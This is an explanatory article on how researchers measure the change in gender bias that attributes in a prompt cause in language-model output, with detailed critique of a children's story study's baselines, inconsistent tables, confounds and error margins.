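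A ratio can also hide a shift past equality. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, examined pictures of people at work, using labour statistics as the baseline instead of a default prompt. The study measures how far the share of men is from 50% in the pictures and in the statistics, and reports the percentage difference. For stereotypically male jobs, the image model Gen-4 showed men 96% of the time against 81% in US data, so its distance from parity was 46 points instead of 31, an increase of 48%. If a model showed 80% men in the stereotypically female jobs, where the US figure is 17%, the distance would go from −33 points to +30, and the formula would return −191%. That looks like a large reduction in bias, but the pictures would be almost as unbalanced as the workforce, in the opposite direction. Contreras also reports a fairness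 score that avoids this problem by using absolute distances from 50%, which penalises a lean in either direction.

### Getting the same change from a regression

Some studies estimate the change with a regression, a formula fitted to the data that predicts a score from the features of each text. For the sample of six stories at the start of this section, the formula would be:

$$\text{gap}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{caring}_i + \text{error}_i$$

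The variable "caring" is 1 for stories whose prompt named the attribute and 0 for the others. Ordinary least squares finds the two coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. With a single 0/1 variable, the best prediction for each set of stories is its average. The intercept $\beta_0$ is therefore the baseline, +0.3, and $\beta_1$ is the change, −0.4. A second attribute would get its own variable and coefficient, again measured from the unconditioned stories. Statisticians call this treatment coding, and the condition without its own variable is the reference category.

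Kumar and colleagues use this method with the no-personality prompt as the reference. Their regression also includes the persona's gender, the type of occupation, the language and the model. The coefficient for a trait such as narcissism estimates how far that trait moves the score from the no-personality baseline, with the other features held constant. This is useful when the conditions contain different mixes of texts, which would distort a simple difference in averages.

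Using a single coefficient for each trait assumes that the trait shifts every model by the same amount. The shifts appear to differ between models, since adding a personality in English raised Gemma's median by 0.054 and Mixtral's by only 0.002. The coefficient averages over such differences. Kumar and colleagues also fitted separate regressions for male and female personas and for English and Hindi, and found that the traits had larger effects on male personas and on English texts.

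Each feature in such a regression has its own reference, and the sign of a coefficient is relative to that reference. GPT-5 nano is the reference model, and all the other models have negative coefficients, so their texts are less male-stereotyped than GPT-5 nano's but don't necessarily lean toward female stereotypes. For example, Llama 3.3's median in English without a personality was +0.018, on the male side of zero.

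Changing a feature's reference category shifts all its coefficients by the same amount, so the baseline cancels out of the differences between them. But a regression can measure a departure from the default only if the data include the default condition. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked for stories for a daughter or a son, never for a child of unstated gender. They coded daughters as −1 and sons as +1, so their coefficient measures the distance from the midpoint between the two, and they double it to get the full difference. For agentic words, the doubled coefficient is 0.082 on a log scale, or 8.5% more in stories for sons. The design cannot show whether "son" raised the number of agentic words above the models' default or "daughter" lowered it.

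## What did the children's story study find with this measure?

Masoudian and colleagues had five models write 148,082 short children's stories, called StereoBias-Stories, and measured how the attributes in a prompt changed the gender gap. They report that naming an attribute usually made the stories less male-leaning. Feminine attributes lowered the gap, while masculine ones raised it above the baseline. For GPT-4o, the reported sizes of the overall decrease and the increase from masculine attributes are hard to reconcile, because the two results seem to use different baselines.

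### How the researchers built the dataset

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and three distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1. The distilled versions are smaller existing models that were trained on R1's output. Their names, R1-7B, R1-32B and R1-70B, give the approximate number of parameters in billions. R1-32B started from a Qwen model and R1-70B from a Llama model, so they differ in more than size.

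Newer models have since replaced all five. The hosting company Groq switched off R1-32B in April 2025 and R1-70B in October 2025, according to its *Model Deprecation* page. Masoudian and colleagues had wanted every model to rate the stories, but they no longer had access to R1-32B, so they used a Qwen model instead. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The study's numbers help show how the method works, but they are weak evidence about current models.

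Each model wrote stories in four settings:

| Setting | Attributes in the prompt | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 0 | 28,668 |
| Single-attribute | 1 | 16,661 |
| Two-attribute | 2 | 19,539 |
| Multi-attribute | 6 | 83,214 |

The researchers generated these stories in three rounds, for one, two and six attributes, and used the unconditioned prompt for 20% of each round. The baseline therefore pools three batches of no-attribute stories. If the batch sizes were proportional to the round sizes, the batches contained about 4,000, 4,700 and 20,000 stories, and most of the baseline comes from the six-attribute round.

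The study chose attributes at random, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to cover. Each model wrote roughly 110 single-attribute stories for most attributes, and about twice as many for happy and bad endings. There are 378 possible pairs, with about ten stories per pair from each model. With six attributes, there are more than 330,000 combinations, even excluding those with two different endings. Each model wrote about 16,600 stories, so it covered fewer than one combination in twenty.

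### The 28 attributes and their labels

Twenty-five of the attributes describe people and three describe how the story ends. Masoudian and colleagues labelled 12 as masculine, 12 as feminine and 4 as both. They also gave each one a sentiment, checking their own judgement against a language model's:

| Label | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Bad ending, aggressive, manipulative, reckless, tyrannical, overbearing, emotionally suppressed | Logic, obligation | Strategic thinking, leadership, assertiveness |
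| Feminine | Indecisive, gossiping, over-emotional, self-sacrificing | Sensitivity, communication | Happy ending, caring, empathetic, supportive, resilient, intuitive |
| Both | Neglectful | Neutral ending, mentorship | Guardian |

The labels come from psychological research on stereotypes. They record which sex people associate with an attribute, whether or not men and women actually differ in it. Some labels seem less well supported. The source cited for "resilient" is a study of what influences women's intentions to become entrepreneurs, which isn't obviously evidence that people think of resilience as feminine.

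The labels for endings are even more indirect. Masoudian and colleagues based them on the "women-are-wonderful" effect, a tendency to associate women with more positive qualities than men, which the psychologists Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described in 1994. Happy endings are therefore labeled feminine and bad endings masculine. The label determines which group average an ending's measured change goes into, but doesn't affect the change itself. Happy and bad endings carry double weight in the single-attribute setting because they have about twice as many stories.

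The attributes' gender and sentiment are also correlated. Among GPT-4o's single-attribute stories, the attribute is negative in 62% of those with a masculine attribute and 30% of those with a feminine one. A simple comparison of masculine and feminine attributes therefore partly measures the effect of sentiment.

### Did the stories contain the attributes?

A change from baseline shows how a model responded to a request for an attribute, but the model may have ignored the request. To check whether the stories showed the requested attributes, Masoudian and colleagues recruited 58 people whose main language was English and asked each to rate five stories. The sample had 280 stories, two per attribute from each model, so most stories probably had only one rater.

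Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a story contained the requested attribute. R1-7B averaged 3.0, the neutral midpoint. R1-32B averaged 3.5, GPT-4o mini 3.7, and R1-70B and GPT-4o both 3.8. Each average comes from about 58 ratings, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.3. R1-7B clearly scored below the best models, but the other four scored too close together to rank.

R1-7B also had the lowest overall quality ratings. Its single-attribute stories averaged about 8 sentences, while the other models' averaged 12 to 15. Stories this short are more likely to have extreme gaps.

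When the models rated a larger sample of 700 stories, GPT-4o's ratings agreed best with people's (rank correlation 0.60). GPT-4o was stricter than the human raters, and its average rating for containing the attribute was 2.3 for R1-7B's stories and 3.6 for its own.

Even the larger models sometimes failed to portray the requested attribute. Asked for a bad ending, R1-32B wrote about a girl named Lily whose ball breaks. Her mother helps her glue it together, and "Lily was happy again". Asked for "neglectful", R1-70B wrote about another Lily, who takes care not to hurt the flowers she picks for a friend. Either story could pull the average toward women without portraying the attribute. When a model often fails to portray an attribute, a change near zero doesn't show that the model has no stereotype about it.

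The researchers also checked whether the models kept writing the same story. They compared the vocabulary of pairs of stories on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same mix of words), and treated an average above 0.27 as a warning sign. No group of stories reached that level. The highest average, 0.168, came from GPT-4o mini's unconditioned stories. Its stories with masculine attributes averaged 0.108 and those with feminine attributes 0.129. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, so these two models' baselines come from a narrower range of stories than their conditioned averages do. A frequently repeated plot with a male hero could raise such a baseline, and adding almost any attribute might then lower the gap by prompting a different story.

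### One, two and six attributes

Masoudian and colleagues first ignored the labels and compared the average gap in each setting. GPT-4o's gap fell from +0.432 with no attribute to +0.283 with one, a drop of about a third. Most of the other models also became less male-leaning, but R1-7B went from −0.057, slightly toward women, to +0.175, clearly toward men.

Across the five models, men still accounted for 61% of the gendered words in the single-attribute setting, a gap of +0.22. GPT-4o mini had the highest male share, at 65%.

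Adding a second attribute lowered the average gap further in all five models. With six attributes, the gap rose again but stayed below its level in the unconditioned stories. Masoudian and colleagues advise caution about this rise because a prompt with six attributes is complicated and the stories cover the possible combinations thinly and unevenly. They put most of the six-attribute results in an appendix.

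The settings also contain different mixes of attributes. In the two-attribute stories, all 28 appear about equally often. In the six-attribute stories, eight of them, including all three endings, "logic" and "sensitivity", appear nearly twice as often as the rest. This probably explains little of the rise, because masculine and feminine attributes make up similar shares of all those named (43.7% and 41.8%). But if "bad ending", for instance, has an unusually strong effect, its frequency would still influence the average.

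### Masculine and feminine attributes

The pattern is clearer when the single-attribute stories are sorted by label. In every model except R1-7B, masculine attributes moved the stories toward men and feminine ones moved them toward women. GPT-4o's changes, for example, were +0.097 for masculine attributes and −0.206 for feminine ones. R1-70B generally showed the largest changes for labelled attributes, followed by GPT-4o. R1-7B's stories moved slightly toward men for both groups, by +0.029 and +0.063, but the model often failed to express the attribute at all, so this result is poor evidence that it lacks the stereotypes.

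Two feminine attributes lowered the gap further than one did, and two masculine attributes raised it further than one did. The six-attribute stories showed the same tendency when the attributes were overwhelmingly feminine or overwhelmingly masculine. Masoudian and colleagues counted more balanced sets, such as two feminine attributes with four masculine ones, as mixed.

When a pair combined a masculine attribute with a feminine one, such as "aggressive" with "caring", the effects largely cancelled and the share of boys and girls in the stories returned close to the model's default. In four of the five models that default was unequal, so combining such attributes would not give a publisher equal numbers of boys and girls.

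### Positive and negative attributes

To separate sentiment from gender, Masoudian and colleagues compared attributes with the same sentiment, leaving out combinations that mixed sentiments. Negative feminine attributes changed the gap by an average of −0.32 across the models, and negative masculine ones by +0.25. Neutral feminine attributes changed it by −0.45, and neutral masculine ones by +0.10. Masculine and feminine attributes therefore differ by 0.57 when negative and 0.55 when neutral, which sentiment alone cannot explain.

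But sentiment does seem to have its own effect. For masculine attributes, the average change falls from +0.25 when they are negative to +0.10 when they are neutral and −0.10 when they are positive. The positive attributes are "leadership", "assertiveness" and "strategic thinking". These are familiar stereotypes about men, yet they moved the stories toward women in every model except R1-7B.

Masoudian and colleagues connect this result with the women-are-wonderful effect. They had already used that effect to label happy endings as feminine, but this doesn't make the argument circular, because it keeps happy endings out of the positive masculine attributes. However, the three groups of masculine attributes differ in more than sentiment. "Reckless" and "leadership", for example, suggest different plots and characters. There are also only three positive masculine attributes, so one unusual attribute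 could shift their average considerably. Comparing "assertive" with a more negative word for similar behaviour would test the effect of sentiment better.

The change of −0.45 for neutral feminine attributes is larger in size than the models' average baseline of about +0.33. If that baseline applies here, asking for sensitivity or communication moved the average past equality, to about −0.12.

### Two tables that do not fit together

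One table in the study gives the average gap in each setting, and another gives the changes for masculine and feminine attributes. The two tables should be consistent, because the overall change with one attribute must equal the weighted average of the changes for the masculine, feminine and shared attributes (the four labelled as both). The study also lists how many stories each model wrote for each attribute, so readers can calculate the change that the tables imply for the shared attributes.

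R1-7B wrote 3,182 single-attribute stories: 1,349 with a masculine attribute, 1,400 with a feminine one and 433 with a shared one. Its average gap rose from −0.057 to +0.175, a change of +0.232. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiplying 3,182 stories by 0.232 gives a total change of about 738.
2. The masculine and feminine groups, which changed by only +0.029 and +0.063, contribute about 126 of this.
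3. The 433 stories with shared attributes must supply the other 612, an average change of about +1.41 each.
4. Adding this to the baseline of −0.057 gives an average gap of about +1.36.

The gap cannot exceed +1. Giving each attribute equal weight, regardless of its number of stories, brings the required average down only to +1.29.

The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a possible but strange answer:

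| | GPT-4o | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.432 | −0.057 |
| Average gap with one attribute | +0.283 | +0.175 |
| Overall change | −0.149 | +0.232 |
| Stories with a masculine attribute | 1,495 | 1,349 |
| Stories with a feminine attribute | 1,474 | 1,400 |
| Stories with a shared attribute | 454 | 433 |
| Average gap the shared stories would need | −0.34 | +1.36 |

GPT-4o's stories with feminine attributes should average +0.226, which is 0.206 below its baseline. For the tables to agree, the stories about guardians, mentors, neglect and neutral endings would have to average −0.34, a much stronger lean toward women than in the stories about caring and gossip.

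The story counts for each attribute add up to 16,885 single-attribute stories, but the dataset summary lists 16,661. The other two settings have similar differences of 1% to 2%. The researchers may have removed some faulty stories between the two counts. These differences are far too small to explain the impossible average.

If both tables average the gaps of individual stories, they cannot both use the stated baselines. Each round probably had its own batch of no-attribute stories, with one table using all three batches together and the other subtracting only the batch from the same round. Masoudian and colleagues do not say whether this is the case. Alternatively, one table may average the gaps of individual stories while the other pools the stories' words.

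Some further evidence suggests that the study's figures draw on different sets of stories. The reported male share for R1-7B in the single-attribute setting is 56%, which implies a gap of about +0.12, not +0.175. Adding back the fifth of the round that used the unconditioned prompt, at the stated baseline, would lower the gap to +0.13, which matches the reported share after rounding.

Separate batches would explain the mismatch only if their averages were far apart. If the shared attributes changed the gap by the same amount as the masculine and feminine ones did on average, the baseline in the second table would have to be about +0.34 for GPT-4o, instead of +0.432, and about +0.13 for R1-7B, instead of −0.057. Each model had roughly 800 unconditioned stories in the single-attribute round, enough that chance would rarely move the average by more than 0.07. The batches would probably have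 to differ for a reason other than chance, such as a different model version or different settings.

R1-7B's single-attribute round looks unusual. For this model, perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, was 10.7 with no attribute, 16.2 with one, 10.3 with two and 10.9 with six. No other model had a jump of this size. R1-7B's male and female words were also about equally common again in the two-attribute stories. Something may have gone wrong with the model in the single-attribute round, although a high perplexity cannot show what.

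For GPT-4o, the choice of baseline decides which of the study's findings holds at its reported size. Under the same assumption about the shared attributes, there are two possibilities:

- If +0.34 is the right baseline, the changes of +0.097 and −0.206 stand, but naming an attribute lowered the gap by only about 0.05 on average, a third of the reported fall.
- If +0.432 is right, the full fall of 0.149 stands, but the stories with masculine attributes average about +0.43, the same as the baseline, so these attributes did not make GPT-4o's stories more male-leaning at all.

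The difference of 0.303 between masculine and feminine attributes is the same in both cases.

Averaging the three batches of no-attribute stories separately would show which possibility is right. Masoudian and colleagues describe the dataset as released for academic use, so others could also check this. In February 2026, the study's preprint page still listed only the original version of 5 August 2025, marked as under review.

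## What makes a prompt a fair baseline?

A change from baseline isolates the effect of an attribute only if nothing else differs between the two prompts. This is hard to achieve because, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?*, every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, which changes several things at once. For example, to ask for a caring character, a researcher has to add words around "caring". Those words make the prompt longer and may introduce other ideas, and the model can react to any of these changes.

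The prompts in Masoudian and colleagues' study of children's stories show the problem. They differ by a single sentence, but that sentence adds three things to the conditioned prompt:

- The story should be about humans.
- It should follow a trait.
- The trait is, for example, "caring".

Only the last of these is the attribute, but the change from baseline includes the effects of all three. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how a prompt's framing affects the results.

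The instruction to write about humans is probably the most important of the unintended differences. The unconditioned prompt allows stories about rabbits or bears, which are common characters in books for young children. If a story calls a rabbit "he", the word counts as male. The baseline may therefore mix stories about people with stories about animals, while the conditioned stories should contain only people.

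### How animal characters could raise the baseline

This mixture would matter if models make animals male more often than they make people male. Finkley and colleagues cite research on children's books that found a stronger gender bias among animal characters than among human ones. They also suspect that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about doctors and flight attendants, but not about talking animals.

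In their generated stories, all six models favoured masculine animals over feminine ones. The last column below shows the average gap when neutral animals are left out:

| Source of the stories | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Gap without neutral animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | +0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | +0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | +0.87 |
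| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | +0.80 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | +0.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | +0.56 |
| People (The Pudding's survey) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | +0.50 |

Every model has a wider gap than the human answers do. Gender also varied by species. Across the models, 66.6% of dogs and 62.3% of bears were masculine, and only 8 of 3,400 bears were feminine, while 96.3% of birds were neutral.

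GPT-4o appears in both studies, so one can estimate how many animals it would take to explain the fall in its average gap from +0.432 with no attribute to +0.283 with one. Suppose that its stories about people always average +0.283, whether or not the prompt names an attribute, and that its stories about animals average +0.87. If a quarter of the unconditioned stories were about animals, the baseline would be:

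$$0.75 \times 0.283 + 0.25 \times 0.87 \approx 0.43$$

The entire reported fall would then come from replacing animals with people, and naming an attribute would have no effect on average.

This explanation is an inference. Masoudian and colleagues do not report how many unconditioned stories are about animals, and the five sample stories they print all come from conditioned prompts. Finkley and colleagues did not have their models write comparable stories about people. Their results also don't carry over directly to the children's stories, because GPT-4o left 57.0% of their animals neutral but used at least one gendered word in every children's story. Either few of those stories are about animals, or GPT-4o is more likely to give an animal a name and a pronoun in a story of 14 sentences than in one of three. R1-7B doesn't fit the explanation, because its reported gap rose when the prompt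 asked for humans and an attribute.

A modest effect of the word "humans" would still change how the study reads. Suppose that this instruction alone lowers GPT-4o's gap by 0.10:

| Attributes in the prompt | Reported change | Change due to the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One masculine | +0.097 | +0.197 |
| One feminine | −0.206 | −0.106 |
| Difference between them | 0.303 | 0.303 |

The difference between the two groups stays the same, as it does with any error in the baseline. But masculine attributes now have nearly twice the effect of feminine ones, whereas before they had half the effect.

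The same correction would affect the finding that positive masculine attributes such as "leadership" moved the stories toward women, by an average of 0.10 across the five models. If the instruction to write about humans lowered the average gap by that amount, these attributes would have no effect of their own. They would still differ from negative masculine attributes by 0.35, so sentiment would still seem to matter.

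Anyone with the released dataset could count the animal stories among the 28,668 unconditioned ones and compare their average gap with that of the stories about people. A better check is to run a third prompt that asks for a story about humans but names no trait, because a model's stories about people may differ when the prompt requires people, and the unconditioned dataset contains no such stories. If the third prompt's average gap matches the original baseline, the mismatch is harmless; otherwise, the new average is the better baseline.

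### One model, opposite defaults

Even a perfectly matched baseline applies only to its own task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini average more than 70% male words in unconditioned children's stories, but they wrote mostly about women in Chen and colleagues' occupation stories.

The occupation prompt specifies a job, which is an attribute, so it is not strictly a default. The two tasks also differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues prompt for an adult worker with a full name, and the resulting texts average 1,388 words. They classify only the main character's gender, while Masoudian and colleagues count every gendered word. Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal. But the reversal is large enough that a claim like "GPT-4o leans toward men by default" is meaningless unless it specifies the prompt.

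No wording is neutral for every model. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the prompt "a human being" produced almost only men in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and mostly women in Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. The words "person" and "individual" were not interchangeable, although they mean nearly the same thing.

### How much small changes in wording matter

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested two prompt features that often differ between studies: whether the prompt mentions gender and whether it gives an instruction. They gave six open models descriptions of a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they".

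One of the four tasks used all four combinations of the two features. Its plainest prompt is an unfinished sentence about the word that comes to mind on hearing the attribute. The other three prompts ask for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a word, turn the sentence into a question, or do both. The remaining tasks used only two or three combinations because some combinations didn't suit them. A multiple-choice question, for instance, makes no sense without an instruction.

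To compare two prompts, Gao and Kreiss add up the absolute differences in the three pronouns' shares and halve the sum:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

If "he", "she" and "they" have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one prompt and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 under the other, the distance is half of 0.4 + 0 + 0.4, or 0.4. This means 40% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they". The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two prompts have no pronoun in common.

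The average effect of the two kinds of change was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender had the larger effect, around 0.6 for most models, while the effect of adding an instruction was smaller and less consistent. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where mentioning gender had little effect and adding an instruction had more.

When a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, "they" consistently became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied by model. Gao and Kreiss think these shifts could be explained by texts about gender bias in the training data using pronouns differently from other texts, so they do not conclude that the models recognise a test.

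Their own prompts are not perfectly matched either. In the multiple-choice templates they print, the version that doesn't mention gender has "He" and "She" among its options, while the version that mentions gender has "He" and "They". If the models saw these exact options, part of the rise in "they" on that task can be explained by its being an option only in the prompt that mentions gender.

Gao and Kreiss then edited prompts from published benchmarks. One, by Onorati and colleagues, asks a model whether men or women prefer a given subject. Gao and Kreiss put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and changed nothing else. These are the bias scores of four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model on two sets of questions, where 0 means no bias:

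| Model | First set, original | First set, edited | Second set, original | Second set, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

All eight scores fell sharply, and both of Flan-T5-large's scores changed sign. If a study used the label in its conditioned prompts but not in its baseline, it would report a large change even for an attribute that had no effect.

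The two prompts in the children's story study match on both features, because both give an instruction and neither mentions gender. But a request that names "gossiping" or "over-emotional" may still contain a subtler cue, because it looks more like a stereotype test than a plain request for a toddler's story does. If that resemblance makes a model write fewer male characters, naming almost any stereotyped attribute would lower the gap. Gao and Kreiss mostly tested explicit mentions of gender, so their results suggest this could happen but don't show that it does.

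### Five possible baselines

The unconditioned prompt is only one possible baseline. Each alternative removes some unwanted differences and changes what the result means:

| Baseline | Example | What the change from it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute | A simple story | The total effect of the added text, relative to the model's default | Includes the effect of every other added word |
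| Placebo prompt | A simple story about humans, set on a Tuesday | The effect of the attribute beyond that of adding a similar sentence | The filler may have gender associations |
| Neutral attribute | A simple story about humans, with the trait "mentorship" | The difference between this attribute and one with no gender stereotype | Someone has to show that the attribute is neutral |
| Average over all attributes | The stories for all 28 attributes together | How this attribute compares with the others on the list | Changes when the list changes |
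| Same occupation | "A nurse", for "a caring nurse" | The effect of the attribute within one job | Needs a separate baseline for every job |

Unlike an unconditioned prompt, a placebo prompt can account for the fact that models react to almost any edit. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure on its own is weak evidence of gender bias.

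The size of the edit also matters. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, and found that the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to 60%. A placebo should therefore alter about as much text as the attribute does. Yang and colleagues matched their paraphrases to each edit in size, and also tried adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment.

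A repeat of an earlier study used the matched paraphrases as the baseline to test how two Llama models respond to changes in a patient's gender or writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect, and none involved gender. All five occurred in the smaller model and came from adding expressive language, such as exclamations.

A placebo baseline can still reveal real bias. In a second experiment, Qwen models classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect that the paraphrases could not explain. Yang and colleagues also warn that a null result does not rule out bias. A paraphrase may accidentally alter the meaning, which inflates the placebo effect and can hide a real effect of the attribute.

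A study can use several baselines at once. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) has one condition with no persona (a described user), one with a persona and a neutral prompt, and one with a persona and an instruction to agree with the user. Comparing the first two gives the effect of the persona, and comparing the first and last gives the combined effect of persona and instruction. The same approach would work for children's stories, as in this invented example:

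| Prompt | Average gap | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Simple story | +0.43 | |
| Simple story about humans | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| Simple story about humans, set on a Tuesday | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| Simple story about humans, with the trait "caring" | +0.20 | −0.10 |

The usual change from baseline would be −0.23, of which "caring" accounts for less than half. Averaging over several fillers would reduce the risk from any one of them having a gender association.

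A neutral attribute is an even closer match, because only the trait in the sentence changes. The children's story dataset contains four candidates, the attributes labelled as both masculine and feminine. However, Masoudian and colleagues gave most of them this label because the psychological literature did not link them to either sex, which is weaker than evidence that people consider them neutral. Someone would also have to calculate this baseline from the stories themselves, because the published averages imply an impossible gap for R1-7B's stories with these attributes. Attributes with a neutral sentiment are no substitute, because they can still be labelled as feminine, as "sensitivity" and "communication" are. Together, those two produced the study's largest average change.

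Using the average over all attributes as the baseline also keeps the wording constant, but it cannot show which attributes moved a model away from its default. GPT-4o's changes for masculine and feminine attributes are about +0.15 and −0.15 when measured from the midpoint between the two groups. They would be equally symmetrical if only the feminine attributes had any effect.

When a prompt names a job, the baseline needs to name the same job, because the job may affect gender far more than the attribute does. Suppose 5% of a model's nurses are men, a gap of −0.9, and 20% of its aggressive nurses are men, a gap of −0.6. Adding "aggressive" moved the gap 0.3 toward men. If the baseline were instead +0.43, taken from children's stories, the same result would be a change of −1.03, wrongly suggesting that the model strongly associates aggression with women.

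### What a matched prompt leaves open

Changing one word in a prompt can change more than one thing in the output. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared image prompts such as "a botanist" with versions that name one demographic attribute. They scored only the attributes that the prompt left open, and bias in those increased when the prompt named another attribute. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues prompted a model to score high or low on one personality trait, its scores on other traits also moved.

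*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) argues that such shifts are expected when a prompt leaves the other attributes unspecified, and that they violate no instruction. In a children's story, "gossiping" might move the plot from a farm to a school and bring in more characters. The gender gap could change because of the new setting, even if the model doesn't associate gossip with girls. A matched baseline captures the word's total effect, including indirect effects like this one. To separate the direct and indirect effects, a researcher would have to fix the setting and the number of characters in both prompts, but the result would then apply only to stories of that kind.

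### The default that users get

Most people use a model through an app, where a system prompt, a set of instructions they normally don't see, comes before their message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface that developers and researchers use. Masoudian and colleagues collected most of their stories through APIs, and the prompts they print include no system prompt. Their baseline may therefore differ from what a parent would get from the same model in an app.

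*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's developer writes one layer of system prompt instructions and a company that builds an app on the model can add another, often without seeing the first. The study's control condition told the model "You are a helpful assistant," so it was not empty.

One study tested whether it matters where information appears in a prompt. Six commercial models described 50 demographic groups to different audiences, and either the system prompt or the user's message identified the audience. When the system prompt said that Claude 3.5 Haiku was talking to a Christian, the model described heterosexual people in religious terms. When the user's message gave the same information, the description was secular. For most models, the negativity of the descriptions varied more between audiences when the information was in the system prompt.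 The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost zero for GPT-4o mini.

In a second task, the models ranked cases by priority, for example for an organ transplant. Neumann and colleagues found that rankings from the two placements were often about equally far from the baseline ranking, yet differed from each other. Distance from the baseline alone would not have shown this difference.

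There is also direct evidence that a default system prompt can add gender to a neutral request. Some image generators use a language model to interpret the user's prompt before drawing. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompt from this step, the link between neutral job titles and gender weakened, and gendered words became much rarer in the model's interpretation. The children's story study includes no comparable test, so the effect of a system prompt on its baseline is unknown.

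A researcher who wants to know how an attribute changes an app's stories should use the app's system prompt for both the baseline and the conditioned stories. If the company doesn't publish that prompt, the researcher can collect both sets of stories through the app. Repeating the comparison through the API would show whether the change depends on the system prompt.

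## When is a change larger than chance?

A change from baseline is the difference between two averages, and both would come out slightly differently if a researcher ran the prompts again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of such a difference. Miller uses it to compare two models, but it works equally well for two prompts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

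SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured change and the change that unlimited stories would give. The standard deviation (spread) of the gaps is $s_1$ for the $n_1$ conditioned stories and $s_0$ for the $n_0$ unconditioned ones. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change.

Masoudian and colleagues do not report the spread of their gaps, but it has an upper limit. A gap lies between −1 and +1, so its square is at most 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so at GPT-4o's baseline of +0.432 the standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.90. It would reach that value only if each story used gendered words of only one gender. A standard deviation of 0.85 for both kinds of story is therefore a cautious assumption.

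With 112 stories for one attribute and a baseline of 5,700 stories, roughly the study's numbers for each model, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85^2}{112} + \frac{0.85^2}{5700}} \approx 0.081$$

The 95% interval is then about ±0.16. If the baseline had only 150 stories, the standard error would be 0.106 and the interval about ±0.21.

These intervals are wide compared with the changes in the study. With 112 stories and the larger baseline, a test at the 5% level would detect a true change of about 0.23 four times out of five. Detecting a change of 0.10 that reliably would take around 630 stories per attribute. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence about groups of attributes than about a typical single attribute.

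### Treating the baseline as exact

Masoudian and colleagues tested their changes with a one-sample t-test against zero. This test divides the average change across stories by its standard error and gives the probability (the p-value) of a result at least that far from zero if the true average were zero. Subtracting the same baseline from every story doesn't affect their scatter, so the standard error reflects only the scatter of the conditioned stories. The test therefore treats the baseline as a known number and drops the second term of the formula.

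Whether this matters depends on the size of the baseline sample relative to the conditioned one. The table gives 95% intervals at a spread of 0.85, for one attribute and for the 1,495 GPT-4o stories with a masculine attribute:

| Unconditioned stories | Interval with 112 conditioned stories | Interval with 1,495 conditioned stories |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline treated as exact | ±0.157 | ±0.043 |
| 5,700 | ±0.159 | ±0.048 |
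| 800 | ±0.168 | ±0.073 |
| 150 | ±0.208 | ±0.143 |

A baseline of 5,700 stories is practically exact for a single attribute and slightly less so for the whole masculine group. If the baseline came only from the roughly 800 unconditioned stories in the single-attribute round, the true interval for the group would be 69% wider than the one-sample test implies.

Some baselines use far fewer texts. Kumar and Gautam (2026), in a thesis on the personality experiment described earlier, subtract the average of three baseline stories for each combination of model, gender, occupation and language. Scores for individual texts in that experiment have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an average of three has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.045. Adding a personality moved Gemma's median score in English by 0.054, and most models' by less. The error in the baseline for a single occupation can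 therefore be as large as the effect, but averaging over all 50 occupations makes the error much smaller.

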